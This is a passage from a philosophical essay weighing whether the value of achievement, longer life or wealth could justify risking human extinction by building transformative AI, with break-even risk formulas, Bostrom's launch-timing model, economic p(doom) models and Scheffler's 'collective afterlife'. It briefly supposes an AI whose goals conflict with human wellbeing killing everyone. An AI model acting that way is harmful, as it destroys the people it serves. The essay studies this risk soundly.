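Perfectionists need a rule for combining many achievements into a single value for a history. The rule most favourable to grand achievement is "maximax", short for maximizing the maximum, which ranks histories only by the highest level of excellence anyone reaches. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen finds this rule in the view Parfit reported, which makes the highest achievements matter most. In Parfit's passage, the rule favours survival because the greatest scientists and artists may not have been born yet. But if someone were sure that the greatest achievement was happening now, the same rule would give them no reason to care what came after it.

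The rule has an older association with Friedrich Nietzsche. Hurka (2007), in *Nietzsche*, attributes to him an anti-egalitarian form of maximax in which everyone should promote the excellence of the few best individuals. *Nietzsche as perfectionist* disputes this reading and interprets his perfectionism as the outlook of a "noble type" of person who sets an ideal for their own life. That outlook would not give everyone else a duty to serve great people.

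John Rawls, the American political philosopher, criticized perfectionism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he quotes Nietzsche saying that humanity must work continually to produce great individuals. Rawls describes perfectionism as the principle that society should maximize human excellence in art, science and culture. Some other writers define it by reference to human nature, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains. Rawls imagines people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing their own talents, social position or beliefs. He argues that they would not agree to maximize excellence, because they share no standard of excellence and might lose their freedom for the sake of someone else's idea of it. They would have even more reason to refuse if they might lose their lives.

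Rawls's argument is about what a society may demand of its members. It leaves open whether a history with higher peaks of achievement is better, so someone could use maximax to rank histories and still agree with Rawls about what people may do to each other.

But maximax is also implausible as a ranking. If Bach is the greatest composer who will ever live, maximax implies that a world with Bach and no other music is as good as a world that also has Mozart, Duke Ellington and every village choir. Hurka criticizes the rule in *Perfectionism*, but he doesn't want to add achievements up either, because then enough barely impressive lives could outweigh a Renaissance. He thinks it more plausible to average excellence across people, or to let each additional life count for less. He prefers a compromise between adding and averaging.

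If achievement is measured by its average level, an early end can be better. Francis Ford Coppola directed the first two *Godfather* films, *The Conversation* and *Apocalypse Now* in the 1970s, and Mogensen suggests that his film career might have been a greater achievement overall if he had retired in 1980 to make wine. His later films may be good by ordinary standards, but they lower the average. Similarly, the average level of excellence across history can fall even though nobody's achievements have negative value.

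Hurka gives a reason to expect such a decline. He thinks that the first ascent of a mountain or the first proof of a theorem is the most valuable, and that repetitions are worth less and less, eventually nothing. If the number of possible achievements is limited, a very long history will eventually consist mostly of repetitions. Mogensen concludes that perfectionism may justify preferring a shorter history for humanity. He compares this to Achilles' choice in the *Iliad* between a short, glorious life at Troy and a long, contented one at home.

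Mogensen's examples support risking extinction less than they seem to. Coppola's imagined retirement ends his career but leaves him alive to make wine. Humanity could similarly complete science and then spend its time on friendship and gardening, but only if it survives. Achilles does die, but he makes that choice about his own life.

### Freedom above survival

Philosophers argued during the Cold War about whether any value is worth the risk of extinction. In 1958 Bertrand Russell argued that it would be better to let a totalitarian power win worldwide than to fight a nuclear war that destroyed humanity. According to Moynihan, Russell's main reason was that despotism can end, as past dark ages did, but extinction is permanent. The American philosopher Sidney Hook disagreed. He objected to the idea of a duty to people not yet born because it seemed to imply that millions of souls were waiting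 for bodies, a "theology" he said he did not share.

Russell returned to the subject in *Has Man a Future?* (1961). He defends Patrick Henry, the American revolutionary who asked for liberty or death, because Henry's death might have helped others to become free. Russell thinks a nuclear war would free nobody and would at best leave harsh governments rationing the necessities of life, since nobody can build a free society on "a world of corpses". He adds that a country may defend its form of government but has no right to kill millions of people in India and Africa who want to stay out of the quarrel.

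Hook (1962) rejected "survival on any terms". He argued that if fear of nuclear war justifies surrender, those who died fighting Hitler could ask why they had to die resisting evils that others now find tolerable. The American Spectator's *Sidney Hook* (1984) quotes him as granting that it is better to be a live jackal than a dead lion, but only "for jackals, not men". Yet Hook also expected that readiness to fight would prevent a war, because the Soviet leaders would never start one unless sure of an easy victory. He was therefore defending a risk he thought the West could keep low.

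Achievement has one advantage over freedom in this kind of argument, because if people complete science and then die out, it remains true that they completed it, while nobody can be free after everyone has died. In other respects Hook had the stronger case. He wanted to avoid a tyranny that already held millions captive, whereas people who postpone transformative AI can still live ordinary lives. Russell's point about reversibility also counts against hurrying, because people can end a delay whenever they choose.

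### Three histories compared

A made-up example shows why the rule for combining achievements matters. Suppose each century has the same number of people and gets a score for its level of achievement. History A lasts 1,000 centuries at level 5. History B lasts one century at level 100, and then everyone dies. History C also lasts 1,000 centuries at level 5, except in the fiftieth, when it reaches 100.

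| History | Sum | Highest peak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: long and modest | 5,000 | 5 | 5 |
| B: brilliant, then extinction | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| C: long, with a later peak | 5,095 | 100 | about 5.1 |

A is fifty times better than B if we add up the scores, but worse under the peak rule. But neither rule ranks B above C. C has the same peak as B and a much larger sum, so even someone who compares peaks first will choose C if they give any weight to the lives and achievements of the other 999 centuries.

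Averaging ranks B above C, but it also ranks B above a much better version of C in which humanity stays at level 100 from the fiftieth century onwards. That version has 951 brilliant centuries, compared with one in B, but its slow start lowers its average to about 95. It is hard to believe that a slow start could make the extra centuries not worth having.

A compromise like Hurka's can favor either B or C, depending on how quickly additional centuries lose value. One simple version multiplies the average by the number of centuries, but counts each century as a fixed fraction of the one before. If the fraction is 90 percent, B scores 100 and C about 51. If it is 99 percent, B still scores 100 but C scores about 510. Anyone who uses this rule to defend B has to explain why later centuries should lose value so fast.

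Parfit's ideal goods, Knutzen's unfinished business and Masny's collective meaning all give people a reason to prevent extinction while there is more to achieve. *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction* (2015) is unusual in arguing that large enough gains before the end could make up for what extinction destroys. To argue that the value of achievement is a reason to *risk* extinction, a defender needs at least two more claims. One is that achievement counts for so much more than wellbeing, ordinary lives and the existence of humanity that a single peak can outweigh them all. The other is that C is not available, because humanity must reach the peak now or will probably never reach it.

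The second claim is easy to overlook when someone presents the choice as one between greatness and stagnation. Building transformative AI later, once people know how to control it, would be a version of C. A defender of the gamble could reply that war or decline may remove the opportunity first, in which case the value of waiting depends on the probabilities. But the gamble can also produce a history worse than B, one that ends just as early without reaching the peak.

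## How a large prize turns into a tolerable chance of extinction

People can agree that succeeding with transformative AI would be worth a great deal and still disagree about how much risk to take for it. Once someone specifies how good success would be compared with the alternatives, they can use expected value to calculate the chance of extinction at which the gamble stops being worth taking.

### The break-even risk

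Let S be the value of success, Q the value of not gambling, and E the value of extinction. If the probability of extinction is p, the gamble has an expected value of (1 − p)S + pE. Setting that equal to Q and solving for p gives the break-even risk:

p* = (S − Q)/(S − E)

Suppose extinction is worth 0 and not gambling on AI is worth 1. If success is worth 2, gambling has the higher expected value whenever the chance of extinction is below 50 percent. If success is worth 10, the threshold rises to 90 percent, and at 1,000 it is 99.9 percent. So anyone who says that AI could make the future ten times better, and who decides by expected value, should accept an 89 percent chance that everyone dies. Few people who say this would accept that risk, which suggests that they either do not mean the number or do not decide by expected value.

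Q includes everything people would achieve and enjoy without transformative AI, but enthusiasts tend to describe S at length and say little about Q, as if the alternative to gambling were stagnation. How much Q reduces the acceptable risk depends on the rule for valuing the two futures, as the made-up histories in the previous section show. History A lasts 1,000 centuries at level 5, and history C is the same except for one century at level 100. Suppose not gambling leads to A, success leads to C, and extinction now counts as zero. If we add up the centuries, success is worth 5,095 against 5,000, and the break-even risk is about 1.9 percent. If only the highest peak counts, success is worth 100 against 5, and the break-even risk is 95 percent.

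The tolerable risk also depends on E, the value of extinction. For de Garis, who values artilects above humanity, E is greater than Q, so the formula gives a result above 100 percent and no risk is too high. Someone who thinks extinction would be much worse than an empty universe, because of how people would die, might set E at −10. A prize worth 10 would then justify a risk of at most 45 percent.

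### Waiting for better odds

The formula compares gambling now with never gambling, but people can usually also try later. Suppose that a later attempt would have a lower risk of extinction, r, and that success would then keep a fraction d of its value. If extinction counts as zero, gambling now is worth (1 − p)S and waiting is worth (1 − r)dS. S cancels out, so the highest tolerable risk now is

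1 − (1 − r)d

If waiting would cut the risk to 2 percent and reduce the prize's value by 1 percent, r is 0.02 and d is 0.99, and the tolerable risk of proceeding now is about 3 percent. That figure is the same whether success would be worth twice as much as the present world or a million times as much. A bigger prize makes gambling look better than never trying, but it also makes losing the prize through haste worse.

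A defender of haste therefore has to argue that d is low, for example because war or decline might remove the opportunity. If the chance of that were 10 percent and a lost opportunity were worth nothing, d would fall to about 0.89 and the tolerable risk would rise to about 13 percent. The increase is real, but it depends on a forecast about war and politics, and praising the achievement doesn't support that forecast.

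Achievement by itself rarely makes d low. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and nobody thinks the proof was a lesser achievement for coming late. A cure is different because patients die waiting for it.

The exception is a gambler who must be there to see the result. Suppose a 60-year-old engineer has an even chance of living another 25 years. If the wait is that long, and success means nothing to him unless he sees it, his d is about 0.5 and he will tolerate a 51 percent risk. He accepts nearly all of that risk so that he can be there himself, but everyone else is exposed to it too. A company that wants to be first has a similar reason to hurry, even though humanity would still have the achievement if a rival succeeded instead.

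### When the prize is longer life

The best-known calculation that supports accepting a very high risk includes a reason to hurry. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day, and that everyone now alive will die within decades unless something changes. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, because the patient will die without the operation.

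Bostrom assumes that people today have about 40 years left on average. He also assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence now therefore increases life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk p below about 97 percent. This is the break-even formula with S at 1,400, Q at 40 and E at zero. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be 33 percent.

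That comparison is between launching now and never launching. Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Each year of waiting costs ordinary deaths, at a rate of 2.5 percent a year, but makes the launch safer. The best moment to launch is when another year would cost as much as it saves. His formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch at once if the risk is below | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
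|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |

The yearly fall in risk is relative, so a 10 percent fall takes a risk of 50 percent down to 45 percent after one year. Delays are longest when research progresses at a moderate rate, because slow research reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, while very fast research soon makes the risk low enough to launch. With progress of 10 percent a year, the highest risk at which people should launch immediately is 19 percent if they have the option of waiting, compared with 97 percent if they don't.

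In Bostrom's refinements of the model, people who care less about distant years should usually wait longer, and a large improvement in the quality of life is a reason to hurry. His fuller model assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using the system widely.

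Bostrom warns that the analysis "does not on its own imply" any particular policy. Nobody controls the timing of AI, and a badly designed pause could shift the work to less careful developers. The calculation also counts only people who are already alive. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, and notes that his earlier paper found even very long delays could be best for them if the delays made extinction less likely.

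In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds these disclaimers inadequate. He grants that Bostrom openly limits the analysis to existing people, but faults him for publishing that half of it first, since policymakers may act on it. He also objects that Bostrom measures people's wellbeing and mostly ignores their preferences. Many people care about what happens after they die, and Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He adds that Bostrom doesn't discuss whether people consent to the risk, which is a separate question from how good the odds are.

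Häggström's doubt about the average person is a guess, but Bostrom partly shares it. He says few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once. He therefore values additional years less the more years a person already has, and finds that the best delays become somewhat longer. This answers the complaint about risk-taking but not the one about the future, because someone who wants humanity to continue can't get that from any number of extra years for living people.

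The prize in Bostrom's model is longer and healthier life rather than achievement, and he mentions glory only in passing, as one of the "idiosyncratic reasons" some people might have for speeding up AI. Someone moved by achievement cannot use his figures, because delay threatens achievement in a different way than it threatens lives. When a physicist dies, other physicists carry on the work, so 2.5 percent of people dying each year does not set science back permanently. The collapse of civilization, however, could end the project. Suppose that collapse has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, and that safety research cuts the risk from AI by 10 percent a year. Someone who cares only about whether the project eventually succeeds should then launch immediately only if the risk is below about 1 percent, compared with 19 percent in Bostrom's model.

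One of Bostrom's examples also shows that his results depend largely on mortality. He says it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that ordinary medicine would soon slow ageing by 90 percent.

### When the prize is wealth

Economists have done similar calculations with consumption as the prize. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In his simplest case, as the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research describes it, AI makes the economy grow very fast but has a 1 percent chance of ending the world each year. Jones assumes that people's wellbeing rises with the logarithm of their consumption, so each doubling adds the same amount. Going from $50,000 a year to $100,000 is as good as going from $100,000 to $200,000.

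With these assumptions, people would run the AI for about 40 years. Their consumption would grow 50-fold, and the yearly risk of 1 percent would add up to a one-in-three chance that the AI kills everyone, a result Jones calls surprising.

The answer depends heavily on the logarithm, which has no upper limit. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) considers other assumptions. It compares an economy that humans run, growing at 1.75 percent a year, with one that AI runs, growing at perhaps 30 percent. If the AI's goals conflict with human wellbeing, everyone dies at once. A parameter called theta measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a theta of 1, wellbeing follows the logarithm, as in Jones's simplest case. Above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling. At a theta of 2, for example, a person who consumes 100 times the minimum needed to stay alive already has 99 percent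 of the wellbeing that wealth could ever provide. More wealth could add at most the remaining 1 percent, so that person should never accept a risk of death above 1 percent for the sake of money.

Assuming growth of 30 percent a year and a 3 percent annual discount on future wellbeing, Growiec and Prettner find a tolerable risk of 45 percent when theta is 1, 0.28 percent when it is 1.5, which they consider realistic, and about 0.001 percent when it is 2. Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028 percent, but their table lists the probability as 0.0028, which is 0.28 percent.

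These tiny numbers also depend on an assumption about how rich people already are. The results in the table fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times the minimum needed to stay alive, which puts people very close to the ceiling before AI arrives. If they started at 50 times the minimum, the same equations would allow much more risk:

| Theta | Tolerable risk in Growiec and Prettner | Tolerable risk starting at 50 times the minimum |
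|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1% |

More risk aversion still means much less tolerance for extinction, but the exact percentages are not very reliable. Growiec and Prettner ask for "due caution" because economists estimate theta from how people handle money over time, and nobody knows whether the same value describes attitudes to the end of humanity.

They also calculate how long humanity would have to last for a planner to accept *certain* extinction in return for fast growth. It would have to last about 42 years after AI takes over at a theta of 1, and about 196 years at a theta of 1.5. The shorter period resembles the brilliant history that ends after a century, except that the brilliance here is high consumption. The planner accepts such an early end partly because of a 3 percent annual discount, which makes wellbeing a century from now count for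 about a twentieth as much as wellbeing today.

As Bostrom notes, Jones finds that people would accept a much higher total risk if AI also reduced ordinary mortality. Extra wealth soon adds little to a rich person's life, but an extra decade gives them more time to enjoy what they have.

These estimates don't settle how to value achievement. Additional consumption is worth less to people because they satisfy their most urgent wants first. Completing science would be a single enormous success, and a theta based on household spending is weak evidence of its value. Someone who believes the achievement argument could accept every economic estimate and still insist that there is no limit to the value of the greatest achievements.

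### Doubling the Earth

Sam Bankman-Fried was unusually willing to accept the consequences of refusing any ceiling. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was at the time a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a hypothetical game with a 51 percent chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears. Cowen asked whether he would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

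If a gamble would either double the value of the present world or destroy it, the break-even risk is 50 percent, so someone maximizing expected value would accept a risk of 49 percent. Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02, and the same reasoning applies to every later round. After ten rounds the expected value is up by about 22 percent, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12 percent. All of the expected value comes from that roughly 1-in-840 chance of having 1,024 Earths. If the rounds continue forever, the expected value grows without limit while the chance of survival shrinks towards zero.

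Bankman-Fried had just said that he felt "very strongly" that someone who wants to maximize total wellbeing should be neutral about risk. He accepted the hypothetical with a few caveats, such as that the second Earth must not be one that people would have settled anyway. Cowen objected that Bankman-Fried would gamble the world into nonexistence, as in the St. Petersburg paradox. The paradox involves a coin game whose prize doubles with every toss, so its expected value is infinite, although nobody would pay much to play. Bankman-Fried answered that he might instead end up with "an enormously valuable existence".

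Bankman-Fried was later convicted of fraud. When Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him in March 2024, he described Bankman-Fried as willing to flip a coin on the survival of life on Earth. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) sets that remark beside the old interview. The fraud doesn't refute the reasoning, and Bankman-Fried was talking about total wellbeing rather than achievement. But the same arithmetic applies to anyone who follows expected value and thinks that ever greater achievements are ever more valuable, so such a person can never stop gambling and keep what humanity has.

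If value has an upper limit, the player eventually stops betting. Suppose nothing could ever be worth more than ten of our present Earths. After three wins the player has eight and can gain at most two more, so the break-even risk for the next round is 2/10, or 20 percent, and a 49 percent risk is far too high. But the player would still accept the first three rounds, which humanity has only a 13 percent chance of surviving. Refusing even the first round requires the stronger view that a second Earth would add less than about 96 percent of the value of the first. Many people would hold that view, because a copy of the world elsewhere does nothing for the people who would die in this one.

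A ceiling on value leads to caution only when life is already close to it, as in Growiec and Prettner's calculations. The value of grand achievements may well have a ceiling, since people can complete science only once. But if completing science is the best thing that could happen and is worth 1,000 times everything else, the break-even risk of extinction is still 99.9 percent. A ceiling can also make people too cautious, because those very near it would have to refuse a one-in-a-million risk of extinction even if success would make their civilization a trillion times larger.

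### Two percent for all the answers

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has put a number on a prize much closer to the one in the achievement argument. In February 2023, while working on safety at OpenAI, he wrote in *Should GPT exist?* that "curiosity and wonder" were a central part of his reason for thinking the company's language models should exist. He suggested that a later model might work out the quantum theory of gravity, or explain consciousness and why there is anything at all.

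Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as those questions have answers. The name refers to the scholar who sells his soul to the devil for knowledge. Aaronson confessed that his own parameter might be as high as 2 percent, though he would not want the answers if everyone died immediately afterwards.

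A break-even risk of 2 percent implies that Aaronson places a modest value on the answers. If extinction counts as 0 and a future without the answers as 1, the break-even formula gives a future with them a value of about 1.02. Aaronson is in effect saying that the answers would add about 2 percent to the value of everything else, whereas de Garis thinks an artilect would be worth more than all of humanity. Both are moved by awe, but they disagree greatly about step 3 of the achievement argument. Aaronson's prize is also *knowing* the answers. If a machine worked them out, Bradford would say that people had learned a great deal but that the discovery was not their achievement.

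Some readers took the 2 percent for a forecast. Aaronson explained in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that it was a risk he would accept, not his estimate of it. He separately estimated, also at about 2 percent, the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead with "extreme caution". He did not take the precision of his estimate very seriously, joking in *On being wrong about AI* that he reached it by taking the geometric mean of the 50 percent his most worried friends would consider sane and the 0.1 percent his other friends would.

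Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, uses the Faust parameter more broadly, to mean the highest risk of extinction from AI that a person would accept for any reason. He presents Aaronson's 2 percent as a risk worth taking for AI's help against other threats, although Aaronson defined the term as the risk he would accept for the answers alone. Häggström doesn't give his own figure, but he says it is far below the present risk, which he puts well into double digits.

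He also shows that much smaller risks look bad in expected-value terms. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls a lot for one technical product. He doesn't consider this decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by huge losses can lead to absurd advice, such as never crossing a street in case it starts a war.

His most useful warning is that repeated risks accumulate. If 2 percent is acceptable for one new model, it would seem acceptable for the next one and for every other company's models. Two risks of 2 percent add up to almost 4 percent. It takes 35 separate risks of 2 percent to make disaster more likely than not, with a 49.3 percent chance that humanity survives them all. Risk accumulates the same way in Bankman-Fried's game, but the odds are worse.

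This calculation treats the risks as independent, which they may not be. If all the danger came from one shared flaw in how companies train their models, 34 safe releases would be some evidence that the next one was safe too. That evidence would be weaker if each model was much more capable than the last, because a flaw that does no harm in a weak system can be fatal in a strong one.

Aaronson's definition avoids the problem if people read it literally, since it sets one limit for one prize. The 2 percent limit then has to cover every model built on the way to the answers. Divided evenly among 35 releases, it allows each a risk of about 0.06 percent, or 1 in 1,700. A company that allowed each of its models the full 2 percent would reach the limit with the first.

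## Why our projects depend on humanity continuing

Most of the calculations above assign extinction a value of zero. This assumes that the end of humanity would cancel the future but leave everything people have already done or begun worth as much as before. Scheffler (2012) gives a reason to doubt this in *The Afterlife*, arguing that much of what people do now has a point only because other people will be alive later. He calls other people living on after one's own death the "collective afterlife". He does not believe in an afterlife in the ordinary sense, and he mainly addresses readers who don't either.

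### The asteroid and the last generation

Scheffler asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal life, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He thinks few people would be indifferent just because they would already be dead, so people care about some things they will never experience. He also doubts that many people would start by weighing the good effects against the bad, although the asteroid would end torture and genocide as well as love and music. They would be dismayed at once, partly because valuing something usually includes wanting it to last.

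The asteroid would also kill everyone's surviving children and friends, and grief for them could explain the whole reaction. Scheffler therefore adds a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. Nobody has to die early in this case, but the people alive grow old with nobody to follow them. James imagines them sinking into apathy, and the government opens porn shops because people are losing interest even in sex. Scheffler doesn't insist on the details, but he finds the general picture plausible. He conjectures that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, stop seeing reasons to pursue them, and become emotionally detached from them.

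Scheffler grants that some of the horror comes from people's fear of growing old with nobody to grow food or nurse them. But he asks readers to imagine robots looking after the last generation in comfort, and finds it incredible that people would then face the end of humanity calmly. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, finds the story less convincing. Society in the novel breaks down partly because people hoard goods for their old age, and in the film version the factions go on fighting even after a baby is born. In any case, a novel is weak evidence of how people would behave, so the conjecture depends mostly on whether readers think they would react as it describes.

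### Which activities need a future

Cancer research is Scheffler's clearest example. Success may come long after today's researchers have died, and a cure would be valuable because it would spare many people from cancer over a long time. If the asteroid were coming, researchers would be less likely to find a cure, and even a cure found tomorrow would not help anyone for long. Much of science, medicine, political reform and environmental protection shares at least one of these features.

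Scheffler is more interested in the fact that researchers happily spend their careers on a cure they don't expect to live to see than in the unsurprising fact that people give up on goals they cannot reach. The researchers' work still has a point if they die before the cure is found, but it would be pointless if everyone else died too.

Scheffler is less certain about scholarship and art. These often have no practical aim, but people usually produce them with an audience in mind. A historian in the infertile world might lose confidence in a planned study of Bulgarian military history, and Scheffler does not think it obvious that this would be a mistake. Traditions are more clearly at risk because part of their purpose is to keep something going. *The Significance of Future Generations* (Altshuler, 2020) extends the point to hobbies. A person may start brewing beer for fun, but someone who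 grows passionate about it usually wants later brewers to continue it.

Scheffler is most tentative about whether daily pleasures depend on humanity's future. Enjoying a good meal does not seem to, but he suggests that people may think of a good life as part of a chain of generations. If so, they cannot assume that a meal or *The Catcher in the Rye* would be as rewarding if humanity were about to end. Relief from severe pain would clearly still matter, and friendship probably would too. Games might also still matter, because a move such as putting a hotel on a Monopoly square never had any point outside the game.

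The value of building transformative AI, like that of cancer research, depends largely on humanity continuing, because most of the cures, discoveries and wealth that its builders promise would go to people over a long future. Like a mountaineer, a builder who cares only about the difficulty of getting the machine to work has less need of that future.

### Losing heart and having reason to

Scheffler distinguishes three claims. The first is that things would stop mattering *to us* if we lost confidence in humanity's future. The second is that they would actually lose value without that future, and the third is that we would no longer be justified in caring about them. His conjecture directly supports only the first.

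To connect the claims, Scheffler imagines offering people in the infertile world a drug that makes them falsely believe that future generations are coming. The drug would restore their enthusiasm, but they would not think it as good as actually having successors. So people seem to assume that the value of their work depends on whether future generations will exist, and not only on believing that they will. Scheffler admits that this assumption could be wrong. He finds that hard to believe about cancer research, but he is unsure about intellectual work.

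The lectures came out as a book, *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), with replies by other philosophers. Susan Wolf, whose account of meaningful lives Masny borrowed, asks how people *should* respond to the news. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she expects it to be disorienting at first but sees no good reason why people should not eventually "snap out of it". They would still have time to make beautiful things, learn and help one another.

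Harry Frankfurt argues in the same volume that the end of humanity would not threaten whatever people value for its own sake. A painter could find it enormously satisfying to produce a marvellous picture even if its audience had only thirty days left. Altshuler answers in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife* by imagining Frankfurt alone on an island with a quill and a scroll, knowing that the sea will swallow the island soon after he dies, before anyone can find it. Altshuler suspects that most people there would not bother to write a reply to Scheffler, even if they still thought philosophy worthwhile in itself. He adds that artists and scholars usually work for an audience, and that achievement is in an important sense "incomplete without an audience".

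The island example shows that writers want readers, but not that they need readers in the distant future. In the infertile world, a philosopher would still have billions of possible readers. Altshuler recognizes this gap in the argument and suggests that approval has to last for some time, because otherwise nobody can tell good work from a fad. That is a reason to want readers for a few more decades, and the youngest members of the last generation could be those readers. Also, on Bradford's theory, a climb can be an achievement even if nobody ever hears about it.

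In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman imagines Alice, who is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it, and the guests won't discuss it with anyone else. Halfway through, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will still see the sculpture and enjoy it just as much, so Timmerman thinks she would be misguided to conclude that it is worth less. He argues that most people's work is like Alice's, because the most common jobs mainly serve people who are already alive.

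Timmerman also thinks that people whose work did lose its point could find other work just as valuable. A cancer researcher, for example, could turn to fighting poverty among people already alive. So the end of humanity need not make anyone's life worse overall, provided that society holds together and people have many years left to change course. They would still have reason to lament it. He compares them to a family who study art for years before a trip to the Louvre, which burns down the night before their visit. They go cycling and sightseeing instead, and have a better holiday than the one they had planned. They can be glad about the holiday and still be right to regret the fire.

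In his Boston Review piece on *Death and the Afterlife*, Mark Johnston raises a more general problem. Suppose a life can be valuable only if valuable lives come after it. Humanity will end some day, and the last people will have no successors, so their lives would lack value. Their parents' lives would then lack value too, and so on back through history, so no life would ever have been worth living. Johnston compares this view of humanity to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money.

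Scheffler says that people need humanity to survive for a long time after them, but not for ever. He discusses Alvy Singer, the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because the end is billions of years away. Scheffler is not sure people have a reason to treat a distant end so differently from a near one.

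The regress begins only if the later lives have to be *valuable*. Johnston is unsure whether Scheffler requires this, but doubts that he can avoid it, because a future in which people only took part in reality shows would be as demoralizing as no future at all. Johnston himself thinks the joy of eating, talking, dancing or making love needs no confirmation from later generations.

These objections count heavily against the idea that nothing would matter without a human future, but much less against the narrower claim that some projects need one. The argument about AI depends only on the narrower claim. A cure for cancer needs patients, but it will help them whether or not their own work has a point, so there is no regress. Timmerman agrees that the cure would lose much of its value if there were few patients left to treat.

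### Whether humanity's survival matters more than one's own

Scheffler's further conclusion, which has attracted more criticism, is that in one respect the survival of strangers matters more to people than their own survival. He argues that people carry on with their lives although they know that they and everyone they love will die, but would be far less able to do so if they knew that nobody would come after them. He also imagines a choice between dying sooner while humanity continues and living longer as the only human being on earth. He would not hesitate to choose the earlier death, but the alternative includes years of complete solitude, which may largely explain his choice.

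Johnston suggests a fairer test. Everyone you care about is in a prison that a bomb will destroy in an hour. You can free them to live out their normal lives, but then a doomsday device will wipe out humanity after the last of them dies. Future people would greatly outnumber the prisoners, so Johnston adjusts the numbers to make the test more even. He then says he does not know what he would choose.

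Altshuler objects that Scheffler compares a shock with something people have always known. People choose their projects knowing that they will die, so the prospect of death does not undermine those projects. The proper comparison would be with immortals who suddenly discover that they are mortal. If they had been planning to document the extinction of every star, their projects would collapse too.

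Hiller finds a logical mistake in the comparison. In Hiller's example, a traveller crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. The traveller can survive losing the apples, but not losing the oranges too. This doesn't make oranges more valuable than apples, because the result would be the same if the traveller lost the oranges first. Similarly, people in the infertile world have neither long lives of their own nor successors, so their despair doesn't show which of the two they value more.

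Hiller's point defeats the ranking, but people still depend heavily on their successors. They cannot live forever, so if they want something to last, they have to rely on those who come later. Bostrom's life-extending superintelligence would offer people longer lives at the risk of losing both their own lives and their successors.

Scheffler's later book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), draws reasons for action from this dependence. As Altshuler describes it, the book argues that people have reason to protect future generations because their own activities would lose value without them. People also have reason to give something back to those generations for making their activities worthwhile. The book further argues that people evidently love humanity already, since so many of their projects aim to leave something behind.

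Someone who shares none of these attachments can still want humanity to continue. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, imagines people who think that only experiences have value, judge actions only by their results, and do not care whether their own values survive them. They would still have strong reasons to want this, because more time allows more good experiences. Cholbi adds that people may react to extinction with horror before weighing any outcomes, but deciding what to do about it requires them to weigh outcomes, including whether future lives would be worth living.

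### What failure would cost

If Scheffler is even partly right, an attempt to build transformative AI that ended humanity would lose more than the achievement its builders hoped for. It would also take away the point of much that other people had already begun, even if they had nothing to do with AI. Children who had learned a dying language from their grandmother would never teach it to anyone, and a drug halfway through its trials would never come into general use.

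The break-even formula can include this loss by giving extinction a negative value. In the earlier example, where success is worth 10 and not gambling is worth 1, counting extinction as −5 instead of 0 cuts the break-even risk from 90 percent to 60 percent. These numbers only illustrate the effect, since nobody has measured how much value unfinished projects would lose.

A value of −5 is an extreme choice. On this scale the entire future without transformative AI is worth 1, so −5 implies that the damage to existing projects would be five times as bad as losing that future. If the damage were half as bad as losing it, extinction would count as −0.5 and the break-even risk would be about 86 percent. Someone who thinks the prize is worth 10 can accept Scheffler's argument and still tolerate an enormous risk. The argument also makes little difference when people can wait for better odds. In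 the earlier example of waiting, with a prize of 10, counting extinction as −5 would lower the tolerable risk of going ahead now only from about 3 percent to about 2.7 percent.

The effect is larger for someone like de Garis, for whom the formula set no limit on the risk. If the machines lost most of their value with no humans left to use or understand them, so that a world of machines alone was worth only 0.5, the formula would set a limit, though a very high one, at a break-even risk of about 95 percent. De Garis would deny that the machines need human heirs, and Scheffler allows in a footnote that nonhuman successors "might provide some consolation", though he doubts that people would find them as good.

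### Three replies for the gambler

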